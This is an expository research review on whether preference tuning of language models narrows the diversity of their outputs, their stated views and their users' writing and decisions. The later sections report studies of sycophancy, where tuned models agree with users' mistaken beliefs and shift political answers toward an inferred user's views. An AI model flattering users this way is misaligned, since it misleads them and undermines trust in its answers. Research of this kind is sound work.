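Shypula and colleagues found that preference-tuned models produced more distinct valid programs than base or SFT models did. Among valid programs alone, the preference-tuned models had more duplicates than the SFT models, but they produced enough additional valid programs to more than make up for the repetition.

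DPO alone did not produce a statistically significant gain over SFT on the programming tasks (p = 0.27). The clear gain came from Tülu models that had also gone through reinforcement learning, which in Tülu 3 uses checkable rewards. That improvement is unsurprising and has little to do with human approval.

For 100 story prompts, GPT-4.1 mini rated the quality of each story and the overlap between pairs, both from 0 to 1. The score for a pair was

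quality of the first × quality of the second × (1 − overlap)

This combined score can rise while stories become more alike. Two mediocre stories (0.5 each) with an overlap of 0.2 score 0.20, while two good stories (0.9 each) with an overlap of 0.6 score 0.32. In the experiment, preference-tuned models similarly scored higher than SFT models on the combined score but lower on difference alone.

The two measurements are useful to different people. A programmer who generates 32 attempts and throws away the failures has more to choose from with a tuned model. But if 32 strangers each ask a tuned model for one story, their stories will be better and more alike than those from an untuned model.

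### A study that blames preference tuning

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) attributes the collapse to DPO and not to SFT, the opposite of the Olmo study's conclusion. Liu tested two chains of checkpoints, one from Mistral 7B to the chat model Zephyr and the other from Llama 3.1 8B to Tülu 3. Liu asked each model 200 TruthfulQA questions, ten times each, and grouped answers that shared at least 40% of their two-character sequences. A question counted as "collapsed" if all ten answers fell into one group.

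| Model | Average groups out of 10 | Collapsed questions out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (base) | 9.28 | 0 |
| After SFT | 8.63 | 3 |
| After DPO (Zephyr) | 8.01 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 9.46 | 0 |
| After SFT | 9.02 | 0 |
| After DPO and reinforcement learning (Tülu 3) | 9.31 | 1 |

Liu bases the conclusion on the right-hand column for Zephyr, where a few questions account for the difference between the stages. SFT and DPO reduced the average number of groups by almost the same amount (0.65 and 0.62). In the Tülu chain, the whole loss occurred during SFT, and later training reversed about two thirds of it. These results support the view that both stages can narrow answers, by an amount that depends on the training recipe, but they do not show that DPO is the main cause.

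Liu found a much larger fall in Qwen3-14B, from 9.26 groups in the base model to 3.58 in the finished one. Qwen's developers released no checkpoint between the two, so outsiders can't tell which stage caused the loss. Much of the fall depends on answer length. Liu had cut the answers off at 40 tokens. On a subset of 50 questions, the finished model's average rose from 3.02 groups at that length to 8.30 at 200 tokens, since longer texts have more room to differ in spelling.

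#### Why the studies disagree

Earlier studies were no more consistent. According to Karouzos and colleagues, one study of story writing traced the narrowing to DPO, one of creative tasks traced it to the reward step, and one of reasoning traced it to SFT. Differences in task and measure explain some of this inconsistency.

Measures of wording and meaning can give very different results for the same answers. When Liu tested Qwen on all 790 TruthfulQA questions, the answers fell into a single group for 40% of questions when compared by spelling and for 79% when compared by embeddings. Often the model had reworded a single answer ten times. Token-level measures can also differ from counts of groups. Liu found that the unpredictability of each token fell by 0.12 at SFT and by 0.28 at DPO, which makes DPO look more than twice as important, but the number of groups in the Zephyr chain fell equally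 at both. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony et al., 2024) also found that SFT and reward-based training affect token-level and answer-level variety differently.

For the worry about homogenization, variety in whole answers matters more than variety in tokens. Token-level measures are what the wedding-party example warned against.

### Habits that base models already have

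Some of the repetition may come from pretraining. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, gave 100 requests from the Artificial Hivemind study to two sizes each of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 at every stage after pretraining. For most requests, the average cosine similarity between a model's 50 answers was already above 0.7 after SFT. DPO and reinforcement learning raised it only modestly.

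The threshold proves little, because Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers with different ideas also typically score about 0.7. The small change after SFT is more informative, but Fortier and colleagues left the base models out of this comparison because those models rarely respond coherently to a plain request. The comparison therefore cannot show whether SFT created the similarity or whether it was already present in the base models.

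Researchers fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors, none of which used the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or their usual images. The fine-tuned model still had a favourite image in its metaphors for every topic except hope. The fine-tuning examples could not have supplied these favourites, so they probably came from pretraining.

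Next, they added one metaphor for each test topic to the training data. An image that had already ranked first for the model then appeared in 48–92% of new metaphors, while one that had ranked sixth appeared in 1–12%. The model did not adopt an absurd image at all. After training on a metaphor that compared time to a sandwich, it still preferred to compare time to a river.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify a habit but not introduce one. Their follow-up weakens this conclusion, because the model learned an absurd metaphor about time when they repeated it five to seven times. A real dataset with millions of examples from two teachers could repeat the teachers' habits far more often.

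#### Prompting a base model like an assistant

Fortier and colleagues also tested base models, which have had no further training. When they asked Llama 3.1 8B to complete "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", it gave varied images, including a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the prompt, 87% of its metaphors used a river. With the same opening, the Olmo 3 base model used a thief in 85% of its metaphors and Qwen3 in 76%. Other topics converged less. The most common image for hope appeared in only 29–34% of metaphors.

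A few friendly words can therefore produce much of the narrowing that people attribute to months of tuning. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) likewise attribute part of this narrowing to chat templates, the fixed markers that separate the turns of a conversation. The 2022 post contains an early hint of this. Text-davinci-002 produced fairly even random numbers when prompted to imitate a Python interpreter, but not when the same code appeared inside a chat.

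The reasoning format seems to matter less, at least in Olmo. When Karouzos and colleagues switched off Think's reasoning, variety did not generally recover, although accuracy fell on many tasks. Models in the One-Word Census did give less conventional answers without reasoning, but that result concerns agreement between models.

Pretraining cannot fully explain the similarity between models. Two of the three base models preferred the image of a thief, while finished assistants from many companies mostly choose a river. Fortier and colleagues also found that tuning sometimes changes a base model's favourite image. Later training apparently selects among the base model's existing habits, and it may select the same ones at different companies.

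Human approval also influences base models. All three learned from text collected after ChatGPT's release, when the web already contained many chatbot answers. A model given "Sure! Happy to help." may continue in the style of an assistant because its training text included such answers. Qwen3 needed less prompting than the others to converge, and Fortier and colleagues suggest this may be because its pretraining included more assistant-like text.

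### Approval inside the example answers

The same problem affects SFT. Suppose one company trains a model on human approval, the model becomes repetitive, and a second developer uses its answers as SFT examples. A comparison of the second developer's checkpoints will show the loss of variety at SFT, before any preference tuning, even though training on approval caused it. AlpacaFarm's examples from text-davinci-003 fit this description, and so do the GPT-4 answers in Olmo's chat data. The same explanation could apply to the census, where the largest shift toward common answers also came at SFT.

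However, imitation can narrow answers even without training on approval. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, attribute the loss of diversity to two effects. A small dataset leads the model to learn the dominant patterns and neglect the rare ones, and the model also forgets some of what it learned in pretraining. Both could happen even if people wrote all the examples.

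The variety of the examples matters too. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) compares training on twelve solutions per problem from one teacher model with training on one solution from each of twelve teachers. After the same reinforcement learning, the model trained on twelve teachers' solutions could solve a wider range of puzzles. Choosing solutions that used different approaches also helped when they all came from one teacher, so the benefit probably comes from the variety of the examples and not the number of teachers.

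Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF handled unfamiliar inputs better than SFT did, and suggested that developers may have to give up variety to get this benefit. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) weakens the case for this trade-off. It reports that SFT on a carefully mixed dataset can generalize better than reinforcement learning, partly because the data cover more of the rarer methods. Some of the apparent differences between training methods may therefore come from differences between datasets.

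### Separating the causes

A fair comparison of training methods requires giving each the same data. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) came close to this in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* They used two-option questions about everyday decisions, where each option expresses one side of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism. They trained models to favour one side using SFT, DPO or RLHF. All three methods made that side dominant, including on topics not covered in training and in free-form answers. With SFT, the models chose that side on nearly all new questions well before finishing one pass through the training data.

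One-sided examples are therefore enough to make a model settle on one view, even without human approval. But the experiment does not cover the case that matters most for the argument about averaging, where people disagree. Dierking and colleagues did reverse the preferred answer on up to 45% of the training questions in some RLHF runs, but their SFT examples always favoured the same side.

The two methods should behave differently when opinion is split. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer B. If the SFT examples contain each person's favourite, a model that imitates them perfectly gives A 60% of the time. Preference tuning on the same people's choices gives A about 98% of the time, according to the amplification formula with β = 0.1 and both answers equally common at the start. An experiment could test this by collecting both kinds of data from the same people and training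 a copy of one base model on each. If the SFT copy stayed near 60% and the other moved close to 98%, the narrowing would come from the pooled score rather than the opinions in the data.

The other suspected causes need comparisons that change one thing at a time:

| Suspected cause | What to compare |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | Base models trained on text from before and after chatbots became common |
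| Narrow example answers | SFT on equal numbers of answers from people, from one model and from many models |
| Chat format | The same model and questions, with and without the chat markers |
| Preference tuning as a method | The same SFT model before and after DPO on pairs with randomly chosen winners |
| Human approval | DPO on those same pairs, with winners chosen at random and by people |
| Checkable rewards | The same checkpoint before and after training on checkable answers alone |

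Only the fifth comparison directly measures the effect of human approval. When winners are chosen at random, no answer has a real advantage, so if the model still became repetitive, the training process would be the cause. Any additional narrowing with human choices would come from what people prefer. The Olmo and Zephyr comparisons cannot measure this effect because models supplied or judged their preference pairs. The summary experiment by Kirk and colleagues used human judgements and found a clear loss of variety, but it had no run with random winners.

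## Whether models express a narrower range of views than people hold

The experiments on training stages mostly measured wording and ideas, so they don't settle whether models also express fewer views. A model's views can be slanted, meaning they lean to one side of where people stand, or narrow, meaning they include few of the views people hold. Homogenization concerns narrowness, but much of the research on political bias measures slant.

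Either can occur without the other. Suppose 100 people rate a proposed tax from −2 (strongly against) to +2 (strongly in favour), and three models each rate it 100 times.

| | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Slanted model | 5 | 10 | 25 | 30 | 30 | 0.70 | 1.14 |
| Narrow model | 0 | 10 | 80 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
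| Slanted and narrow model | 0 | 0 | 10 | 80 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.45 |

The slanted model favours the tax on average, but its answers cover the whole scale and vary as much as people's do. The narrow model's average matches the public's exactly, but it never takes a strong position, and a test that reported only averages would not detect this. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites evidence of the same distinction in real models. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi mapped which political views models will express or refuse to express, and found that the width of this range is distinct from a model's average ideology.

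A single answer can also contain several views. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on yes-or-no questions with evidence on both sides. The base model mostly argued for one side, while the chat model mostly presented both. The chat model's answers to a question were more alike, but each one contained more information. Whether this counts as narrowing depends on the method. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), for example, treats an answer that takes no position as a kind of refusal.

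### Comparing models with opinion polls

The standard method comes from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), which compares models' answers to multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls with the answers of the US public and of 60 demographic groups. The usual measure of the gap is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest total movement of probability that turns one distribution into the other, where each amount moved is multiplied by the number of steps it moves along the scale. In the tax example, the slanted model is 0.70 from the public and the narrow model 0.60. The distance combines slant and narrowness, so a large value does not show which fault a model has.

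As Ziaei (2026) summarizes in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Santurkar and colleagues found that models tuned on human feedback leaned left compared with US demographic groups and poorly reflected some groups, such as people aged 65 and over. That finding is about slant, while *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) came closer to measuring narrowness. On two sets of survey questions, base models matched people's answers better than tuned models did, because the tuned models put most of their probability on one or two options.

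Base models may have come closer to people's answers partly because they spread their probabilities more evenly across the options. If the public splits 60/40 on a question, a model that picks between the two answers at random is off by 10 percentage points, while a model that always gives the majority's answer is off by 40. To test this, Sorensen and colleagues shuffled each model's probabilities among the answer options, which keeps the spread but removes any link to the options' content. Shuffling generally increased the distance from people's answers. The base models' answers therefore seem to have reflected something about public opinion, although spread alone explained part of the match.

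### Stating the range of opinion and voicing it

A tuned model may be able to describe a range of opinion that its own answers do not show. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested the two abilities separately in *Emulate or Estimate?*, using 59 questions about the economy from a 2019 Pew survey. In one test, each model repeatedly answered as a survey participant, in its own words, and another model sorted the answers into the survey's categories. In the other, the model directly estimated the percentage of people who chose each option. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the real results, so lower is better.

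| Model | Answering as participants: base | Answering as participants: tuned | Estimating percentages: base | Estimating percentages: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.460 | 0.347 |

When they answered as participants, two of the three tuned models did worse than giving all four options an equal share, which scores 0.582. They did so even though the researchers had set a high sampling temperature of 1.5 to encourage variety. The base models' lead was weaker on a measure that ignores the order of the options, where they beat equal shares in only 11 of 21 comparisons. But in direct estimates the tuned models were generally better, and Claude Opus 4.6, which has no public base version, did best at 0.267.

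The tuned models therefore still contained the information that people disagree. A tuned model may give a good summary of what Americans think about inequality, but may also give the same opinion to many people who ask for one.

Ziaei measured the loss of spread more directly, using questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll. Each model received a short description of a real respondent and had to predict that person's answer to one of six questions. Ziaei then divided the standard deviation of the predictions by that of the real answers, so a ratio of 1 means the predictions varied as much as people's answers did. The ratio was 1.22 for the Llama 3.1 70B base model, and for its Tülu 3 versions it was 0.59 after SFT, 0.64 after DPO and 0.60 after reinforcement learning. The base model exaggerated people's differences, so part of the drop corrected that exaggeration, but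 SFT reduced the spread to well below the human level. As with the stories and contested topics in the Olmo study, most of the narrowing happened before preference tuning.

Part of this narrowing comes from trying to predict each person's answer correctly. Suppose 70% of a group gives one answer and 30% another, and the descriptions of these people don't show who gives which answer. A model that always predicts the more common answer is right 70% of the time, whereas one that predicts the two answers in proportion is right 58% (0.7² + 0.3²). Ziaei's most accurate model, which had extra DPO training on survey answers, was right 57.9% of the time but kept only half of the spread in human answers. For Nigeria it kept 11%. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 barely increased the spread, though Ziaei did not try higher values.

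A simpler test suggests that much of the mismatch with polls is overconfidence. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) tested a small tuned Llama model whose average distance from Pew results was 0.22. Using the same higher temperature for every question reduced the distance to 0.17. A higher temperature spreads out a model's answers but cannot change which one it favours, so this gain came entirely from reducing narrowness. Fine-tuning the model on the public's response percentages reduced the distance to 0.13 on questions it had not seen.

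### The five-country survey

Polls measure what people believe, which may differ from what they want a chatbot to tell them. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) asked 15,000 people which chatbot answers they preferred. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person judged answers to 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as for productivity tips or a funny wedding toast.

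For each prompt, people chose among four short answers. Three were written to express different values, one at each end of a scale and one balanced, and the fourth was a default answer from Llama 3.3 70B. Most of the prompts used one of two scales from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family and respect for authority, to secular-rational values. The other goes from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasize autonomy, tolerance and participation. A traditional or survival answer counted as 0, a balanced one as 0.5 and a secular-rational or self-expression one as 1. Each person's score on a scale was the average of their choices.

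Zhang and colleagues then had 21 models answer the same prompts freely. GPT-4o judged which way each answer leaned by comparing it with the balanced one. In a check on the prepared answers, its judgments matched human labels in 80–91% of cases. People's scores spread in all directions from the centre in every country, while nearly all the models' scores in English fell in the secular-rational and self-expression corner.

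The paper's best-known figure is that the models' English answers align with 41% of human preference scores. To calculate it, the researchers took the lowest model score on each of two scales and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. This method includes people whose scores are far from every model's and excludes people who fall just below either minimum, so the figure doesn't mean that the models satisfied 41% of people's preferences.

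Another reason people's scores are more scattered than the models' is that each person's score averages over fewer choices. About 14 of each person's 20 prompts concerned the two scales, and the main analysis dropped default answers, which Americans chose 61% of the time. That leaves a typical American with roughly three choices per scale. If people picked at random among the three value-laden answers, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.24 around the centre. The models' scores average over all the prompts, so chance affects them much less.

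A second test avoids this problem. Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers to the same prompt from a model and checked whether any of them expressed a given value. They report that in 60–80% of cases, none of the four was traditional or survival-oriented. (Averages elsewhere in the paper differ somewhat, with no traditional answer in 85% of cases and no survival-oriented one in 70%.) Raising the temperature did not reliably make such answers more common. The models could write them, and did so much more often when asked for several answers with diverse values. This is the study's strongest evidence of narrowness, because it shows that a view many people chose rarely appears unless someone asks for it.

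### The models are not at the centre

The survey is also a problem for the idea that models converge on the population's average view, because people's scores centred on "balanced" but the models' scores did not. If 30% of people like the traditional answer best, 40% the balanced one and 30% the secular one, and people at either end rank the balanced answer second, its Borda score is 0.70. The other two answers score 0.40 each if people who favour balance are indifferent between them. Optimizing average approval should then make the models cluster around balanced answers.

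This objection is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. A person can average 0.5 without liking balanced answers, for example by choosing a religious answer about grief and a secular one about parenting. More importantly, the scores leave out the default answer, which was often the most popular. People chose it in 61% of cases in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with 25% expected by chance. The default generally leaned toward secular-rational or self-expression values. When the researchers included it, people's scores shifted toward self-expression but remained balanced between traditional and secular values.

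Zhang and colleagues had a good reason to exclude the default answer, since including it often gave people two answers at one end of a scale and only one at the other. It may also have won because it answered the question naturally, while the other three had to express a value. Still, an answer that most people choose from a set of four would also win when their pairwise comparisons are averaged. Models could therefore lean away from the public's average values while giving answers that most people approve of, because approval also depends on tone and usefulness.

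#### Raters, company policy and pretraining

A slant could also arise because the raters differ from the public. Rater pools are often small. Zhang and colleagues note that 115 people judged the answers in Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness data, and that 28 of them did most of the judging. If such a group is more secular than the public, training on its average approval would make models more secular too. Recruiting representative raters might not fix this, since they cannot choose a traditional answer if they aren't shown one.

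Company policy could also produce a slant, whatever the raters think. Developers write guidelines on how a model should handle religion or politics, and the example answers and raters' instructions follow them. Separating the effect of policy from that of raters' taste would require comparing two models trained on the same prompts by the same people under different guidelines.

The evidence for an effect of pretraining data is better. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, had models estimate the distribution of answers to 144 World Values Survey questions, without naming a country. They scored how well the estimates matched the answers from each of 66 countries and regions, on a scale from 0 to 1. DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese company, scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.895 for Chile, but 0.786 for Egypt and 0.788 for Myanmar.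 For China it scored 0.817 with questions in English and 0.850 with questions in Chinese. If local raters or company policy determined a model's views, a Chinese model would probably be closer to Chinese opinion than to American opinion.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the abundance of English and Spanish text online explains the pattern, but acknowledge that the high scores for Mongolia and Slovakia do not fit this explanation well. The five-country survey also suggests that training text plays a role, because some models' answers shifted toward traditional and survival values in Hindi. Human preferences differed little between the five countries, so the shift does not simply reflect what Indian users want.

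Pretraining can't explain all of the narrowing, because base models match polls better than tuned models do. In Ziaei's tests, a gap between Western and other countries appeared in the 70B model only after supervised fine-tuning, although a smaller Qwen model showed little gap at any stage. Most plausibly, pretraining makes some views more available and later training concentrates the answers on them. How much of that concentration comes from human approval is unknown.

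### Agreement with the user

Training on approval can also make a model's stated views more varied. If raters reward sycophancy, a model learns to give different answers to people with different opinions.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how preference tuning can increase sycophancy. They consider prompts in which the user states a false belief, and sort the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. Their result for the optimal model amounts to

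odds of agreeing after tuning = odds before × M(agree) / M(correct)

where M is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's answers of that kind. Suppose the reference model agrees 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer has a reward 0.2 higher than every correcting one, which corresponds to a rater preference of only 55/45. At β = 1, the tuned model agrees 23% of the time. At β = 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of e², about 7.4, and it agrees 65% of the time.

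Training can make agreement less common even when raters prefer it in most comparisons. If their choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula, the effect of weak optimization depends on the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, taken over pairs with one agreeing and one correcting answer. Suppose raters favour the agreeing answer by 55/45 in nine such pairs and the correcting answer by 90/10 in the tenth pair. The first nine pairs contribute 9 × 0.20 = 1.8 and the tenth contributes −2.2, so the reward favours correction on average. Under strong optimization, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can reverse this, because exp(r/β) gives them so much weight.

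Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with a user's mistake than to answers that correct it. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, then generated and scored 64 answers of each kind per question. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on about 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the others.

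These were factual questions, and on most of them the true answer still earned a higher reward. Questions of values have no correct answer to offset the appeal of agreement, so the effect could well be larger for them, but the experiment did not test this. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answers, as when a company trains on feedback from users, because people may reward answers that match their own opinions.

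An experiment with people supports the assumption that they reward agreement. For *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) recruited a representative sample of 1,000 people in the United Kingdom. Each discussed a topic, such as higher taxes for the rich, for three to five minutes with a version of GPT-5 instructed to argue for or against it. People rated assistants that shared their opinion as more competent, trustworthy and warm, and were more satisfied with them. The effects were modest. A difference of one standard deviation in agreement was associated with a difference of 0.16 to 0.22 standard deviations in competence, trust and satisfaction. Each person met only one assistant, so the study does not show how often an agreeing answer would win a direct comparison, but even a small lead would be enough for strong optimization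 to favor agreement.

#### How far stated views move

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested whether models change their political answers to suit the user. They gave six leading models 500 Pew questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. When the prompt gave no information about the user, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70–77% of questions. That share fell to 14–43% when the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", and rose to 85–93% when the user identified as a progressive Democrat.

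The much larger shift to the right may mean that models already treat an unknown user as left-leaning. When asked which answer the person wanted to hear, the models picked the one typical of Democrats 75% of the time, even without any cue. But they also had less room to move left, and a model's account of its reasons may not describe what produced its answer. The wording is another weakness because a model could interpret it as a request to answer from a conservative point of view. Still, the result shows that the slant audits report depends partly on who seems to be asking.

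Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested how a user's opinion and identity each affect a model's stance. Thirteen models commented on 450 invented news events, in prompts that included a user's opinion, a description of the user's political type, both or neither. Both shifted the models' stances, but some models responded more to opinion and others more to identity. When a prompt included both, the combined shift was generally smaller than the sum of the separate shifts. Models may also adapt to a user's politics when the prompt doesn't describe them. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) cites a finding by Bisbee and colleagues that models adjusted their agreement and confidence to match a user's inferred ideology in most conversations.

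#### Variety that no single user sees

Sycophancy makes a model's answers vary more across users without showing any one user more views. Suppose 60% of users favour a policy and 40% oppose it. If a model endorses the policy to everyone, no user hears the minority's view from it. If it agrees with each user, 40% of its answers oppose the policy, which matches public opinion exactly, but each user hears only their own opinion. If it gives everyone the same account of both sides, its answers don't vary, but every user hears both views. Matching the population's distribution of views is therefore a poor goal on its own.

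Adapting to a user's identity can even reduce variety within a group. A model that knows only that someone is conservative has to guess their opinion from what conservatives usually think, so a conservative who wants stricter pollution rules gets an answer meant for someone who doesn't. When models played members of different groups, Grief-Albert and colleagues found that the tuned models made the differences between groups about twice as large as they really are, while the base models shrank them to about 70% of their real size. So a company could make its model's answers differ more between groups and still fail to reflect people whose views are unusual for their group.

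## Whether people who use these models come to think and write alike

The last premise of the argument is that people who use these models become more alike. They could become more alike in what they write, decide or believe, and any of these can happen without the others. A student may use a chatbot's sentence without believing it, and two investors may choose the same fund while disagreeing about economic policy.

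Most experiments compare people who use an AI model with people who work alone. Any shared source of help, even a popular textbook, can make people's work more alike, so this comparison can't show that training on human approval is responsible. To test that, researchers would have to give some people a model tuned on human approval and others the same model without that tuning, then compare how much each group's texts or choices vary. To study beliefs, they would also need to ask people's opinions again weeks later. Only one of the experiments below comes close to this design, and it measured writing.

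### Essays written with a base model and a tuned model

Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, hired 38 experienced writers to write short essays on ten topics, such as the most important things students learn at school. In each session, a writer produced one essay alone, one with the base model GPT-3, and one with a version of the feedback-tuned InstructGPT. When using a model, the writer could press a key to see five possible continuations, then accept, edit or ignore them. The experiment produced 300 essays, 100 for each condition.

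Writers accepted suggestions about 70% of the time with either model, and roughly a third of the text came from the model. Padmakumar and He had another model summarize each essay as a list of key points, then measured how much the lists for the same topic overlapped in wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap was 0.154 for essays written alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. The InstructGPT essays were significantly more alike than either of the other groups. The GPT-3 essays did not differ significantly from those written alone, so AI help in general doesn't explain the greater similarity.

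The effect is small, an increase of about 8% over writing alone. The significance tests probably overstate the certainty, because they treat each essay's score as independent even though every pair of essays counts toward two scores.

The software recorded every keystroke, which allowed Padmakumar and He to trace the extra similarity to its source. InstructGPT's five suggestions resembled one another more than GPT-3's did (0.20 against 0.11), and so did the key points it contributed to different essays. The writers' own key points overlapped with one another to the same extent whichever model they used, and their own phrases were no more repetitive than when they worked alone. The essays became more alike because they contained InstructGPT's text, while the writers themselves apparently wrote as before.

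The two models differ in more than feedback, which seriously weakens the comparison. According to *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023), the tuned model, text-davinci-003, descends from a different base model that OpenAI had built for writing code. It then went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as well as RLHF. SFT, which trains a model to imitate example answers, might have produced the effect alone, since it caused the largest loss of variety in Olmo 3. Repeating the experiment with successive Olmo 3 checkpoints would separate the effect of SFT from that of preference tuning, but it would not isolate the effect of human approval.

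### Stories and ideas

Other writing experiments have no base-model condition, but they show when AI help makes people's writing less varied. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for young readers. One group worked alone, another could request a single story idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories. Access to five ideas raised ratings for novelty by 8.1% and for usefulness (roughly, how publishable the story was) by 9.0%, and the least creative writers gained the most.

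The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser measured the cosine similarity between each story and the average of the others in its group, on a scale of 0 to 100. It rose by 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 with up to five. Scores among people working alone spanned 8.1 points, so the increase was about a tenth of that range. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains from using the ideas but readers get less varied stories.

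Anderson and colleagues (2024) compared ChatGPT with another creativity tool rather than with no help. According to the summary in *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), ChatGPT's users came up with ideas that were less distinct in meaning. Getting help is therefore not enough by itself to explain the narrowing, but the two tools may differ in many ways besides training on approval.

*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled the early experiments and found that AI help reduced the variety of ideas by 0.86 standard deviations, a large effect. But the estimate comes from only six comparisons in four studies, and the results varied widely. Two of the comparisons come from Doshi and Hauser's experiment and share its single group without AI. One of the studies appears to have compared stories by people with stories by 60 models, which doesn't involve people working with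 AI. Without the most extreme result, the estimate fell to 0.66.

More varied suggestions might prevent some of this narrowing, since stories built on more varied ideas should vary more. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) concludes that using different AI personas can reduce the effect that Doshi and Hauser found.

#### Ideas or wording

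The effect also depends on what people use AI for. In a metaphor-writing experiment by Dong and Yakura (2026), some people worked alone, some received AI-generated metaphors, and some thought of their own metaphor and used AI only to help explain it. AI-generated metaphors raised the average cosine similarity to the rest of the group by 0.036. Help with the explanation alone raised it by 0.007, which could easily be due to chance. But when Dong and Yakura compared the metaphors and explanations together, help with the explanation raised similarity by 0.046, because people had kept their own ideas but expressed them in a more uniform style.

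About half of the comparison covered people whose first language was not English. Working alone, they produced more varied metaphors than native speakers did, with an average similarity of 0.398 against 0.421. With AI-generated metaphors, the figures were 0.451 and 0.457. The difference nearly disappeared, but this change was not statistically significant. If the pattern is real, AI ideas reduce a group's variety most when its members would have produced the most varied ideas on their own.

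Readers still rated people who had used AI ideas as more creative. They judged each metaphor separately and could not see how many others resembled it, so, like the raters who train a model, they could reward habits that make a collection repetitive.

*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) reports that in most of this research, the person controls the text and the AI makes suggestions. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) adds that the experiments cover few tasks and user groups. People who ask a chatbot for a complete draft might lose more variety than these experiments suggest.

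### Decisions after talking to a sycophantic assistant

AI advice can make people's decisions more alike even when the AI isn't trained on human approval. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research on AI at work, describes a study by Riedl and Bogert of 52,000 chess players who used AI analysis tools. The feedback improved their play, but they converged on similar opening moves. Chess programs are designed to win games, so training on human approval cannot explain this result.

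The usual fear about chatbots and decisions is that a sycophantic assistant will drive people further apart, because encouraging people who start on opposite sides might make each more extreme. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* with about 1,500 American adults. The study used 30 tasks from research on economic choices, such as estimating a tax bill, investing money, and sharing money with a stranger.

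Each person completed ten tasks. In each, they read about a decision and said whether they were leaning toward a higher or a lower answer. In some tasks they then decided immediately, and in others they first talked to an assistant for up to four minutes. The assistant used GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. It had either instructions like an ordinary chatbot's or instructions to help people feel confident in the way they were leaning.

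The ordinary assistant was already sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, but it still brought people's choices closer together. Without a conversation, the average choices of people who leaned toward higher answers and people who leaned toward lower ones were 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary assistant reduced this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, with both groups moving toward the middle.

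| Assistant | Considerations that supported the user | Change among people leaning higher | Change among people leaning lower | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62% | −0.11 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| More sycophantic | 77% | −0.01 | +0.02 | −0.03 |

The more sycophantic assistant removed most of this convergence, but neither assistant was sycophantic enough to leave people further apart than having no conversation would have.

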